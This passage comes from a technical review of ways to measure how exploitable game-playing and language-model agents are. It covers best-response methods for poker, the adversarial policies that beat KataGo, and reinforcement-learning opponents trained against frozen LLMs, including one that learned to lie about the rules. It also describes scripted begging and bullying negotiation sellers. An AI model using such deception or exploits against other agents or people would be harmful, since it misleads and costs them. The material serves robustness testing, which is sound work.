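| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 2,429 |
| "Full cards" program | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,607 |

All four competition programs lost at least 3,302 thousandths of a big blind a hand to some version of LBR, more than four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. Yet in the 2016 competition, the top three programs beat each other by fewer than 24 thousandths a hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition, even though Act1 was harder to exploit. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by about a twentieth of LBR's best result against the 2016 version.

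Most of the losses occurred because the programs' developers had saved memory by grouping similar hands and computing one strategy for each group. LBR distinguished every hand, so it could exploit the differences between hands in the same group.

The "full cards" program didn't group hands, but its strategy covered only folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. LBR lost 536 to it when limited to the same four actions, although an exact best response using them would have won 90. When LBR could use bet sizes that the strategy didn't cover, it won 2,403. A tester who stopped after the first few runs would have concluded that the program was very hard to beat.

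Giving LBR more bet sizes doesn't always increase its winnings. When it could choose from 56 bet sizes in every round, it won much less from the two Hyperborean programs than when it could only fold or call, because it made big bets too early. It is therefore worth running several versions of LBR and reporting all the results.

DeepStack, a program that beat professional players at no-limit hold'em, did much better. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) reports that LBR lost to DeepStack in four configurations, by between 383 and 775 thousandths of a big blind a hand. This suggests that DeepStack doesn't have the older programs' glaring weaknesses. However, the result doesn't provide a useful lower bound, because exploitability is never negative.

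LBR is still in use, partly because it takes relatively little computation. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), testing one saved version of a poker agent with LBR took about 12 hours of processor time, while comparing it with Slumbot took about 120.

### Approximate best response

LBR's rule for valuing a hand works only in poker, so Timbers and colleagues developed *approximate best response* (ABR) to work in almost any two-player zero-sum game. ABR tracks beliefs as LBR does but replaces the one-step look-ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations of the game, more of them from moves that have gone well so far.

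Each simulation draws a hidden hand for the target from the current beliefs and plays forward, using the target's own strategy to choose the target's moves. When the simulation reaches a position that the search hasn't explored, a neural network estimates the payoff from there. The network trains on the results of ABR's games against the target, so it gradually learns where this target makes mistakes. In the games with hidden information, ABR ran 800 simulations before each move.

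Timbers and colleagues compared the two methods on three simple hold'em players whose exploitability is known exactly.

| Target | True worst-case loss (big blinds, both seats added) | Share found by LBR | Share found by ABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 99% | 69% |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 65% | 99% |

Each method missed about a third of what the other found. LBR did well against the caller because its assumption that nobody bets again is accurate for that player. To make the most of a random player's mistakes, an attacker has to plan several moves ahead, which LBR can't do. Running both methods and keeping the higher figure would have found about 99% or more in all three cases, but no one would have known which method to trust without the exact answer.

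(The paper's text calls this game no-limit hold'em, while the table's caption says limit. The numbers fit limit much better, since the best response to an always-calling player wins about 50 big blinds a hand in Lisý and Bowling's no-limit game.)

ABR also came close to the exact answer against the agents trained with A2C. It found 97% of the worst-case loss in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc, where the near-equilibrium opponent had won only about 30% of that loss. Against a random Leduc player, ABR found 86% with its neural network and 99.6% when it stored its estimates in a table, so the network's errors caused most of the 14% shortfall.

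ABR took 150 seconds to reach this accuracy on Leduc, about five million times as long as the exact calculation, so it makes sense only where the exact method can't run.

### Attacking chess and Go programs

Timbers and colleagues also trained their own versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, and attacked them with ABR. Each experiment used 64 specialised processors to play games and four to train the network for about a day. Chess and Go have no hidden information, so the attacker had no hidden state to estimate.

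In chess, ABR learned to beat a version of the target saved after 50,000 training steps, but not versions saved after 100,000 steps or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never happened to win against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. The target's network couldn't beat the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish without search, and with search it beat level 5 but nothing higher. So a tester could probably have beaten the target more often by running Stockfish at a high setting than by training an attacker from scratch.

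One suggestion is to start the attacker with a network that already predicts the outcomes of the target's games against itself, instead of a random one. An attacker that begins with some skill is more likely to get an early win to build on.

The Go target was much stronger, winning every game against two established Go programs with its network alone. ABR still learned to beat it reliably, no matter how much the target searched. The attacker kept playing until the board was nearly full, and then both sides passed, which ends the game. At that point the target predicted a certain win for itself. Human players would have removed the attacker's dead stones (those that can't escape capture) and given the target the win, but the software counted those stones as live and gave the attacker the win.

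Whether this is a real weakness depends on the rules under which the target will be used. The target had trained under the software's rules and should have learned them, so by the formal definition it was highly exploitable. But the result doesn't show that anyone could outplay it under the rules people use for Go. A tester should look at how the attacker wins before reporting its win rate.

### What these methods need from a language model

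To update its beliefs about the target's hand, an attacker needs the target's action probabilities for every hand it might hold. For many conventional poker programs, one calculation covers every hand. Lisý and Bowling estimate that local best response (LBR) with n bet sizes then takes about n + 1 times as long as ordinary play. If the target has to decide separately for each hand, the factor rises to as much as 1,326n + 1. This is the case for language model agents, since every possible hand needs its own prompt.

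Suppose LBR is choosing between a pot-sized bet and going all-in, with four public cards on the table. The target could hold any of 1,035 hands. Sampling 40 replies for each hand and bet takes 82,800 queries for this one decision. Lisý and Bowling played 100,000 hands for each result. Even with one such decision per hand, that would be about 8.3 billion queries, or more than three months at 1,000 replies a second. Each belief update after an earlier action could require up to 49,000 more queries.

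If a model answers without reasoning, a tester who has its weights could avoid most of this by reading the probabilities directly, which takes one run per hand and bet. Otherwise, the obvious way to reduce the work is to take fewer samples. Lisý and Bowling tested a version of the "full cards" program that responded partly at random to unfamiliar bets, and estimated each of its probabilities from 10 samples. LBR still won 1,981 thousandths a hand.

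Poor estimates make the attacker play worse, but they don't invalidate the lower bound, because the score comes from hands the attacker has played. The target's real move must be sampled separately from the replies used for the estimates, or the attacker would learn something about the target's random choices. If the target takes an action 5% of the time with some hand, a sample of 10 replies will miss that action about 60% of the time, and the estimated probability will be zero. If the target then takes that action, multiplying by zero rules out the hand for the rest of the deal. Adding a small amount to every estimate prevents this.

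The tester could also search against a stand-in that needs less compute than the target. Timbers and colleagues did this in chess and Go. The target's raw network chose its moves in the attacker's simulations, while the full target with search played the real games. For a language model agent, the stand-in might be the same model with reasoning turned off, or a small model trained to imitate the agent's replies. The score would still be a valid lower bound on exploitability, but a poor imitation could easily make the search miss the best attacks.

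Poker programs often save work by treating suits as interchangeable, which reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169. This is riskier with a language model, which may respond differently to the same hand in different suits. Even GPT-5.3 sometimes misread whether its two cards shared a suit.

A deeper problem arises if an agent keeps its reasoning in the conversation, because its hidden information then includes everything it has privately written so far as well as its cards. To find out what it would do now with a different hand, the tester would need the reasoning it would have written earlier with that hand while taking the same actions. ABR requires listing every possible text with its probability, and there are far too many. The problem disappears if the software deletes the reasoning after every move.

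In a negotiation, the hidden information may be much simpler. A buyer's secret price limit might have only 50 plausible values, so it is easy to track beliefs about it. But the buyer acts by writing sentences, and it is very unlikely to write any particular message, whatever its limit. The tester therefore can't estimate these probabilities by counting replies without grouping messages, for instance by the price they offer. The attacker also needs a short list of messages to choose from, as in Gemp and colleagues' games.

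### No published test on a language model player

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to have run LBR, ABR or an exact best response against a language model player in a game with a sequence of moves. The closest work is the decision-by-decision study by Kingston and colleagues, but their opponent that tried to infer the model's hidden cards assumed the model was playing an equilibrium strategy, so it wasn't responding to the model's actual strategy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which combines language models with reinforcement learning in Liar's Poker, trained best-response opponents, but against its reinforcement learning agent.

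The number of queries required doesn't explain the gap in the smallest games. Kingston and colleagues ran their models on their own servers at a temperature of zero. For a model with no memory of earlier hands, one query for each of Leduc's 936 information states would therefore have revealed its whole strategy, and their models made almost 1.2 million decisions in the main experiment.

### When a model writes its strategy as code

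Testing is much easier when the language model writes a program that plays the game. In September 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* reported exact exploitability for such programs. Gemini 3.5 Flash repeatedly revised code for Monte Carlo tree search, and the system evaluated about 6,400 candidate programs in each run. The finished programs play without calling a language model.

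These programs search afresh at every move and choose partly at random, so they don't store a table of probabilities either. The researchers ran each program 20 times in every information state, averaged the results into a table and computed the exact best response to that table. For Liar's Dice, this took about 490,000 searches, which is manageable for fast code but would be expensive for a language model that reasons before every move.

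The table shows exploitability averaged over the two seats, with 1,000 simulations per move. CFR is a self-play algorithm that reduces regret.

| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard tree search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Model-written search | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| With model-written rules for judging moves and positions | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
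| With a model-written routine for guessing hidden cards as well | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| CFR after 100 rounds | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

The model-written search was 37% less exploitable than the standard one in Leduc, but no better in Liar's Dice at this number of simulations. This is a respectable result, since nobody had selected the programs for low exploitability. But the model-written search was still about 10 to 25 times as exploitable as a short run of CFR. One reason, according to the paper, is that more simulations push the search toward choosing the same move every time in a given situation, which makes it predictable.

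The paper suggests that the card-guessing routine backfired because it assumed that an opponent's actions reveal its cards, but a worst-case opponent can act deceptively. That is plausible, but the table makes the effect look larger than it is. Averaged over all configurations and search lengths tested, the routine raised exploitability by only about 0.06 in Leduc and 0.02 in Liar's Dice, and slightly lowered it in Kuhn poker.

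These figures describe the programs, not the model that wrote them. If an agent rewrites its code between matches, the tester has to fill in the table again for each new version. Exact testing is still limited to games with up to about 100,000 information states, even when the strategy is ordinary code.

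## Training an opponent against a frozen agent

Reinforcement learning can train an opponent without estimating the target's action probabilities. Local best response and approximate best response need those estimates, which is why they take so much compute against a language model. In reinforcement learning, the opponent plays the target thousands of times, and a training algorithm raises the probability of moves that earned more than usual.

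### How the training works

The tester freezes the target, then wipes its memory after every game. The opponent can then treat it as part of the environment, like a blackjack dealer who follows fixed rules. *Active Attacks* (2025) describes this setup for tests that try to provoke harmful replies. One language model writes a prompt, the frozen target answers, and a separate classifier rates the answer. That rating is the first model's reward. In a game or a negotiation, the reward is the opponent's own payoff instead.

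Training repeats these steps:

1. The opponent plays a batch of complete games against the target.
2. The algorithm compares the payoff of each game with the average of similar games.
3. It adjusts the opponent's weights so that the messages and moves from better games become more likely and those from worse games less likely.

Training usually stops short of a best response, so in a zero-sum game the trained opponent's winnings give another lower bound on exploitability.

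Piche and colleagues keep the comparison in step 2 fair by replaying games with the same random draws. Suppose the opponent plays four games with identical hands and earns 20, 30, 30 and 60 points. The 60-point game is 33.3 points above the average of the other three, so the algorithm reinforces what the opponent did in it. The 20-point game is 20 points below the average of the other three, so the algorithm discourages what the opponent did in that one. If the opponent had earned the same score in all four games, every difference would be zero and it would learn nothing from them.

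The tester needs to control the opponent's weights but can query the target through a provider's paid service. The cost then depends mainly on how many replies the target gives during training. In the negotiation game that Piche and colleagues designed, the target gives two replies in each of ten rounds, a message and a proposal. Training with 64 games per step therefore takes 1,280 replies a step, or 192,000 over 150 steps. Their run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, cost about $300 in fees and took about 56 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At 5 cents a reply, the same number of replies would cost $9,600, and a careful tester would want several runs.

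### The attack on KataGo

The best-known success of this method is against KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes training opponents against frozen copies of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. As in approximate best response, it used the network to predict KataGo's moves when searching ahead.

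The opponent started with a random network and would have learned little from losing every game to a strong version of KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early saved versions and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. Its network also learned to predict details such as who would own each point on the board, so it could learn even from games it lost.

The first opponent Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. This barely changed KataGo's strength, but the opponent lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

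They repeated the training against the patched program and got an opponent with a different trick. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The trick also works on the original program, and more search only partly helps:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Opponent's win rate |
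|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

If two optimal players each take black in half their games of Go, each wins half of them on average. KataGo lost 97.3% of its games to an opponent that itself loses to human amateurs, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

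Training the ring-capturing opponent took 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor of the time, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Copying the trick takes almost no computing. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones, a huge handicap.

### Defences against old and new attacks

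KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then resumed the opponent's training against this version. The retrained opponent built the ring in a slightly different way and won 47% of 400 games, even when KataGo used 4,096 steps.

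In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a Go program around a *vision transformer*, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design made it focus too much on local patterns.

| Defence | Result against old attacks | Result against newly trained attacks |
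|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo of December 2023) | Never lost to the original opponent | Lost 65% of games with 4,096 search steps |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Lost a few percent of games to attackers it had trained against | Lost 81% with 512 steps to one attacker and 42% with 65,536 steps to another |
| Vision transformer | Lost 2.5% to the original opponent with 512 steps | Lost 78% with 65,536 steps |

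Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, but one got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 steps. Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker with 6% of the computation used to train the target.

The defences did increase the computation needed to train an attack. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender to resist them. But a tester who had only replayed known attacks would have thought all three programs were nearly safe.

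In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer networks and cut the ring attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%, measured on 24 games by the original opponent. This improvement may not hold against an opponent retrained to beat the new design, since the pure transformer also did well against the original opponent but did worse once Tseng and colleagues retrained the opponent against it.

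Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program trains only by playing against itself. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the research by their organisation FAR.AI, raises the same possibility.

### A small model that learned to lie

Piche and colleagues brought the method to language models with a game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, while the other player values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both request coins at the same time. If they request more than ten in total, the coins are split in proportion to their requests. They learn each other's hands and requests before the next round.

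Two honest players who always give all the coins to the one who values them more average 50 points a round each, while two who always ask for everything average 27.5. The table shows a round in which the target has rock and the opponent has scissors, so the target values the coins more.

| What happens | Opponent's points | Target's points |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest, and the target takes all ten coins | 0 | 100 |
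| Both ask for all ten | 5 | 50 |
| The target believes a false claim and asks for none | 10 | 0 |

A successful lie earns the opponent 5 more points than asking for everything does, and leaves the target with 50 fewer. So an opponent trained only to maximize its own points can still do the target a lot of harm.

The opponent in the experiment was Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The frozen target was GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 120 billion and ran at its low reasoning setting. The opponent did poorly at first, but began to exploit the target after about 50 training steps, or some 3,200 games. Averaged over three runs, the opponent's payoff kept rising while the target's fell.

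The trained opponent sometimes lied about the rules. When it had scissors and the target had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock. It therefore valued the coins more, it said, and the target should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. It surely knew enough to reject the claim, but in the conversation that Piche and colleagues show, it reasoned about arithmetic and never considered that the other player might be lying.

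When Piche and colleagues trained models against copies of themselves in the same game, the models became greedy in a different way. They told the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins. The opponent seems to have learned to make the false claim about the rules by practising against a target that would accept it.

The run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result, with the same lie, after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues could do this run only once because of cost and usage limits, so it is weaker evidence. Both targets are well behind current models and used little reasoning. They might have detected the lie with more reasoning.

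The targets' payoffs may also fall partly because the opponent learns to play the game properly. A beginner that asks for too little leaves the target with more than a competent player would. To separate this effect from exploitation, a tester could measure the target's payoff against a competent opponent that never trained against it.

### A target that made cooperation pay

Piche and colleagues also trained an agent to be hard to exploit, using a method called *Advantage Alignment*. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent credit for actions that raise its own payoff. Advantage Alignment adds a term that gives the agent credit for helping the other player if the agent has been doing well so far in the game, and for hurting the other player if the agent has been doing badly. The resulting agent behaves much like tit-for-tat.

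The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split. Piche and colleagues trained the "cooperator" to maximise the two players' combined payoff and the "greedy player" to maximise only its own.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy player | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy player | Greedy player | 27.5 | 27.5 |
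| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy player | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Always asking for all ten coins guarantees an average of 27.5 points, whatever the other player says or does. The Advantage Alignment agent gets 1.3 points less than that against a greedy player but 14 points more against a copy of itself. That looks like a good trade for an agent likely to meet cooperative partners.

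When Piche and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new opponent against it, the opponent learned to cooperate because cooperating gave it the highest payoff. This result is an average over eight runs. It is a good sign, especially since an opponent trained the same way had exploited GPT-OSS-120B in the same game.

However, it doesn't show that the agent is unexploitable. Piche and colleagues tried only a small opponent with one training method, and a larger model might find a lie that works. The method for producing the agent is also unreliable. Two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. The successful agents also took some advantage of the cooperator, so they aren't purely cooperative.

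### Targets that learn while they play

When an agent learns from its encounters, an opponent can try to influence what it learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* with copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model.

Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The target updated its weights after every episode, while the opponent, called the *shaper*, updated its weights only after the whole trial, based on its total payoff over all five episodes. The shaper could therefore learn to sacrifice points early if that made the target easier to exploit later. Its prompt included a count of all the outcomes so far, which showed how the target's behaviour was changing.

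For comparison, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of ordinary learners that each updated after every episode. One game was chicken, in which each player either swerves or drives straight, and both do badly if neither swerves.

| Game | Average per round for two ordinary learners | Shaper's average | Target's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
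| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the target could have secured 1 point a round by always defecting. The shaper cooperated just enough to keep the target cooperating, then gradually cooperated less. In matching pennies, the target lost nearly every round, although random play would have guaranteed it a tie on average. Deng and colleagues' results rule out such losses in the long run for a no-regret learner, so the target evidently wasn't one.

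Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of the current episode, but this did not produce the same effect. The shaper's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from training on the whole trial.

These results are dramatic, but the players chose between two actions with a single token and couldn't talk to each other. A large agent that reasons before acting may not be as easy to lead. Testing this on a real agent would also take more compute than attacking a frozen one, because the tester has to run the agent's learning process in every trial.

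### Opponents written as programs

A language model can also attack a target by writing a program that plays against it and revising the program after each set of matches. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) studied how much it helps to know the target's strategy. Its targets are fixed programs that language models wrote for earlier tournaments, so the results don't cover language models as targets.

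In the first part of the study, a model watches the target play and tries to write a copy of its program. The model can also write opponents that force the target into situations that reveal how it plays. Copies written by twelve models closed 34% to 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the target's actual choices. Targets that won more often were no harder to copy.

Rahmani and colleagues then had five models write programs to beat 20 of the targets in four games, with five rounds of matches to learn from. The challengers worked under one of three conditions:

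- *blind*, with only the rules of the game
- with a recovered copy of the target's program
- with the target's original program

All five models won least often when blind, more often with the copies, and most often with the original program. Models that did badly when blind gained the most. GPT-5 gained little overall because it could work out a good strategy from the match results alone.

(The paper's main text counts 540 tournaments and its appendix counts 720. At 150 simulated games per tournament, only 540 fits the total of about 81,000 games that both report.)

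The copies probably look more useful here than they usually would be, because Rahmani and colleagues chose the targets that the models had copied best. But challengers received the code with advice to write a robust program and a warning against fragile exploits. An opponent used to measure the worst case should look for fragile exploits, so challengers might have gained more from the code without that warning.

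A recovered copy could also stand in for the target during training, using less compute. This is less likely to work for a language model agent, which may choose at random or change its behaviour with the wording of a message. Rahmani and colleagues' targets read no messages and did not adapt.

### What a failed attack means

If a trained opponent can't exploit the target, the target may be robust, or the training may have gone wrong.

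| What the tester sees | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent earns about the same in every game | Too little training signal | An easier version of the target, or a more detailed payoff |
| Payoffs vary but don't improve, or the opponent's messages stop making sense | A weak or broken learner | Other settings, random seeds and starting points |
| The same training exploits weakened versions of the target but not the target itself | The target resists this kind of opponent at this budget | A larger budget or a different kind of opponent |

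An opponent can only learn from an exploit after finding it by chance, as the failed attacks on chess programs suggested. Suppose an untrained opponent would trigger a certain weakness once in 10,000 games. In a run of 150 steps with 64 games each, or 9,600 games, there is about a 38% chance that the weakness never appears. Training first against weaker versions of the target helps, as it did with KataGo. So does a payoff that reflects small improvements. The proportional split in Trust-and-Split gives both players some feedback in every round, whereas a rule that gave them nothing without an agreement would often leave the opponent with no differences in payoff to learn from.

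Details of the learning algorithm also matter. When Piche and colleagues stopped comparing games with the same random draws, the training for their robust agent stalled at 27 points a round instead of reaching 41. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to alter the text that language models receive. None of the reward designs and training settings they tried was consistently the best. A tester who tries only one setup may therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the target.

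One attacker's failure can make an agent look safer than it is. In the Go experiments, one attacker's win rate stalled at 4% against the program from the nine-round defence when that program used 4,096 search steps. Another attacker won 42% of games against the same program even when it used 16 times as much search.

During the nine rounds, three of the attackers had also done poorly against the versions of the target they trained against. The final attacker beat all of those versions, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck. Running every attacker against every version of the target takes little compute and can catch such cases.

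Another check is to test attacks with the target's defences removed. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) does this with attacks on a humanoid robot. The researchers exclude from the scores any attack that fails to disrupt the undefended robot, so that a useless attack doesn't count as a success for the defence. With a language model agent, a tester could turn off reasoning or remove warnings about manipulation from the prompt.

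The most direct check is to plant a weakness and see whether the opponent learns to exploit it. For example, a tester could copy the purchasing agent with the secret $500 limit and add an instruction to accept the next offer within its limit if the seller mentions storage fees. The seller then trains against this copy with the usual budget and no hint about the flaw. If it never discovers the flaw, its failure against the real agent is very weak evidence that the real agent is hard to exploit.

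Planting several weaknesses of different difficulty is better. Suppose an untrained seller would trigger one weakness once in 100 conversations, another once in 1,000, and a third once in 10,000, and the trained seller finds only the first two. If it then finds no flaws in the real agent, that is some evidence that the agent has none as easy to trigger as those two.

In Trust-and-Split, the cooperator could serve as a ready-made weak target. A greedy player that had never trained against it earned 50.6 of a possible 55 points a round. A new training setup that can't reach about 50 points a round against the cooperator isn't ready for a harder target.

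A successful attack also needs checking, because the opponent may only have sabotaged itself. In one cooperative game that Lauffer and colleagues used, every target scored zero because the opponents stopped collecting coins.

Planted weaknesses show only that the training can find flaws the tester could imagine. People used and studied KataGo for years before Wang and colleagues' opponent exploited its blindness to rings, and probably no one would have thought to plant that weakness.

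## Testing agents against pressure and deception in negotiation

Training an opponent against a language model agent can take tens of thousands of conversations. Most tests of negotiating agents use something cheaper, which is another language model with instructions to plead, bully or lie. These opponents keep to the rules of the game and win by what they say, as the trained opponent in Trust-and-Split did when it claimed that scissors beat rock. (Planting instructions in material the agent reads is a different kind of attack and needs different tests.)

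### How a bargaining test works

The tester privately tells the buyer the most it may spend and the seller what the item cost. The difference between these amounts is the *surplus*, which the two sides divide if they make a deal. They then negotiate a price, which determines how much of the surplus each side gets. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced an early platform for running such negotiations between language models.

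In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from Amazon price records. One product is a cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer may spend up to $56 and the seller paid $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76. If they agree on $30, the buyer gets $26 of the surplus (79%) and the seller gets $6.76 (21%).

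The buyer's score for a deal is

score = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

A buyer scores 1 if it gets the item at cost, and 0 if it pays its whole budget or the talks end without a deal. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the negotiation ends with a score of −1. For some products the cost is above the budget, so the buyer should walk away.

Each side can send up to six messages. A message contains private reasoning, talk and a formal action, such as an offer of $30. Software removes the reasoning before the other side sees the message, and it blocks any sale below cost. Because the offers are formal, nobody has to work out the agreed terms from the conversation.

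### Sellers that beg, insult or refuse to move

Liu and colleagues ran each buyer four times on each of 128 products. The seller was Qwen3 30B, a mid-sized open model, which received ordinary instructions at first and then a paragraph describing a persona. The begging seller pleads desperately at every turn, the insulting seller uses threats and harsh language, and the unyielding seller praises its own position and refuses almost every offer. One of the buyers was a copy of Qwen3 30B they had trained by reinforcement learning to raise its score. The table shows average scores for nine of the 16 buyers. The other seven scored between −0.22 and 0.29 against the ordinary seller.

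| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, trained to bargain | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.227 | 0.026 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 0.345 | 0.188 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning | 0.234 | 0.226 | 0.035 | −0.031 |
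| Qwen3 235B | 0.112 | 0.043 | −0.017 | −0.037 |
| Qwen3 30B, untrained | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.007 | 0.053 | −0.345 | −0.523 |

(These figures come from the paper's appendix. For GPT-5.4 at high reasoning, the main text gives 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one. It also gives lower figures for GPT-5.4 without reasoning.)

GPT-5.4 scored near zero against the unyielding seller because it rarely reached a deal, not because it overpaid. At high reasoning it reached a deal in 6.6% of negotiations, compared with 91.8% against the ordinary seller, and it never offered more than its budget. Failing to buy from a seller who won't sell does little harm if the buyer can shop elsewhere.

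Llama 3.3 70B did give in to the unyielding seller, offering more than its budget in 52% of negotiations, compared with 16% with the ordinary seller. An average score hides this difference, so a tester should report deals, refusals and broken limits separately.

Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". That explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's scores, which were 0.380 against the begging seller and 0.402 against the ordinary one. The difference is within the margin of error, so the begging had little or no effect. GPT-5.4 was already missing out on a lot of money against the ordinary seller.

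### Whether the personas paid

Every completed deal splits the whole surplus between the buyer and seller, so the deal rate minus the buyer's share is a rough estimate of the seller's share.

| Seller | Seller's share against GPT-5.4, high reasoning | Seller's share against the trained buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52% | 15% |
| Begging | 51% | 7% |
| Insulting | 41% | 23% |
| Unyielding | 4% | 27% |

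Even with the lower scores from the paper's main text, no persona earned more from GPT-5.4 than the ordinary seller did, so a seller who wanted money would not have used any of the personas. The unyielding seller hurt GPT-5.4 mainly by giving up its own profit, which is the self-sabotage that Lauffer and colleagues tried to exclude. Against the trained buyer, however, the unyielding approach was the most profitable of the four.

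So a persona that works on one target may fail on another. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paired seven prompts against one another, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational", and likewise found that none was consistently the best. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a large competition between negotiating agents, and found that warmth was crucial to success. Instructions that stressed dominance could win better terms but didn't necessarily lead to more agreements. As in the poker tournaments, those results depend on which agents entered.

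Scripted personas are easy to run and repeat, so like other fixed opponents they are useful for tracking progress. But they aren't tailored to the agent's weaknesses. If an agent holds out against a seller whose only instructions are a paragraph telling it to beg, we learn little about how well the agent would resist a seller who had studied it.

The trained buyer gives an idea of how much more an opponent built to beat a particular seller can take. It was trained against a frozen copy of the ordinary seller for 60 steps of 512 negotiations each, or about 31,000 in all. The seller kept about 52% of the surplus against GPT-5.4 but only 15% against the trained buyer. The trained buyer also did well against a seller it had not trained against, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning, scoring 0.408 compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

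In the cologne negotiation, the trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and said it could go no higher, though its limit was $56. The seller accepted the claim in its private reasoning and took the $30. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and then offered $56, telling the seller that this was its maximum.

An agent can also go beyond a fixed script by searching over possible messages during the conversation. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' method, the agent comes up with five different strategies at each turn and writes a message for each. It then simulates the rest of the conversation with a second model that imitates the other side, and sends the message that led to the best result. In repeated negotiations, this method beat the other prompting and search methods in most comparisons.

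How well the search works depends on how accurately the imitator predicts the target. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the error in a simulated payoff is at most the sum of the imitator's errors at each of the target's turns. If the target has five turns left and the imitator's probabilities are off by 2 percentage points at each, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.10. A tester can avoid this error by querying the target itself, but the search still covers only the messages that the attacking model generates.

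### Agents that give away their user's secrets

Price shows the result of a negotiation but not what went wrong in it. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two such failures directly: revealing facts that the other side can use, and basing decisions on manipulative material. Its benchmark has 10,298 cases, 1,041 of them for testing. The leak cases cover bargaining, disputes and applications to gatekeepers. The manipulation cases cover financial advice, shopping and finding information.

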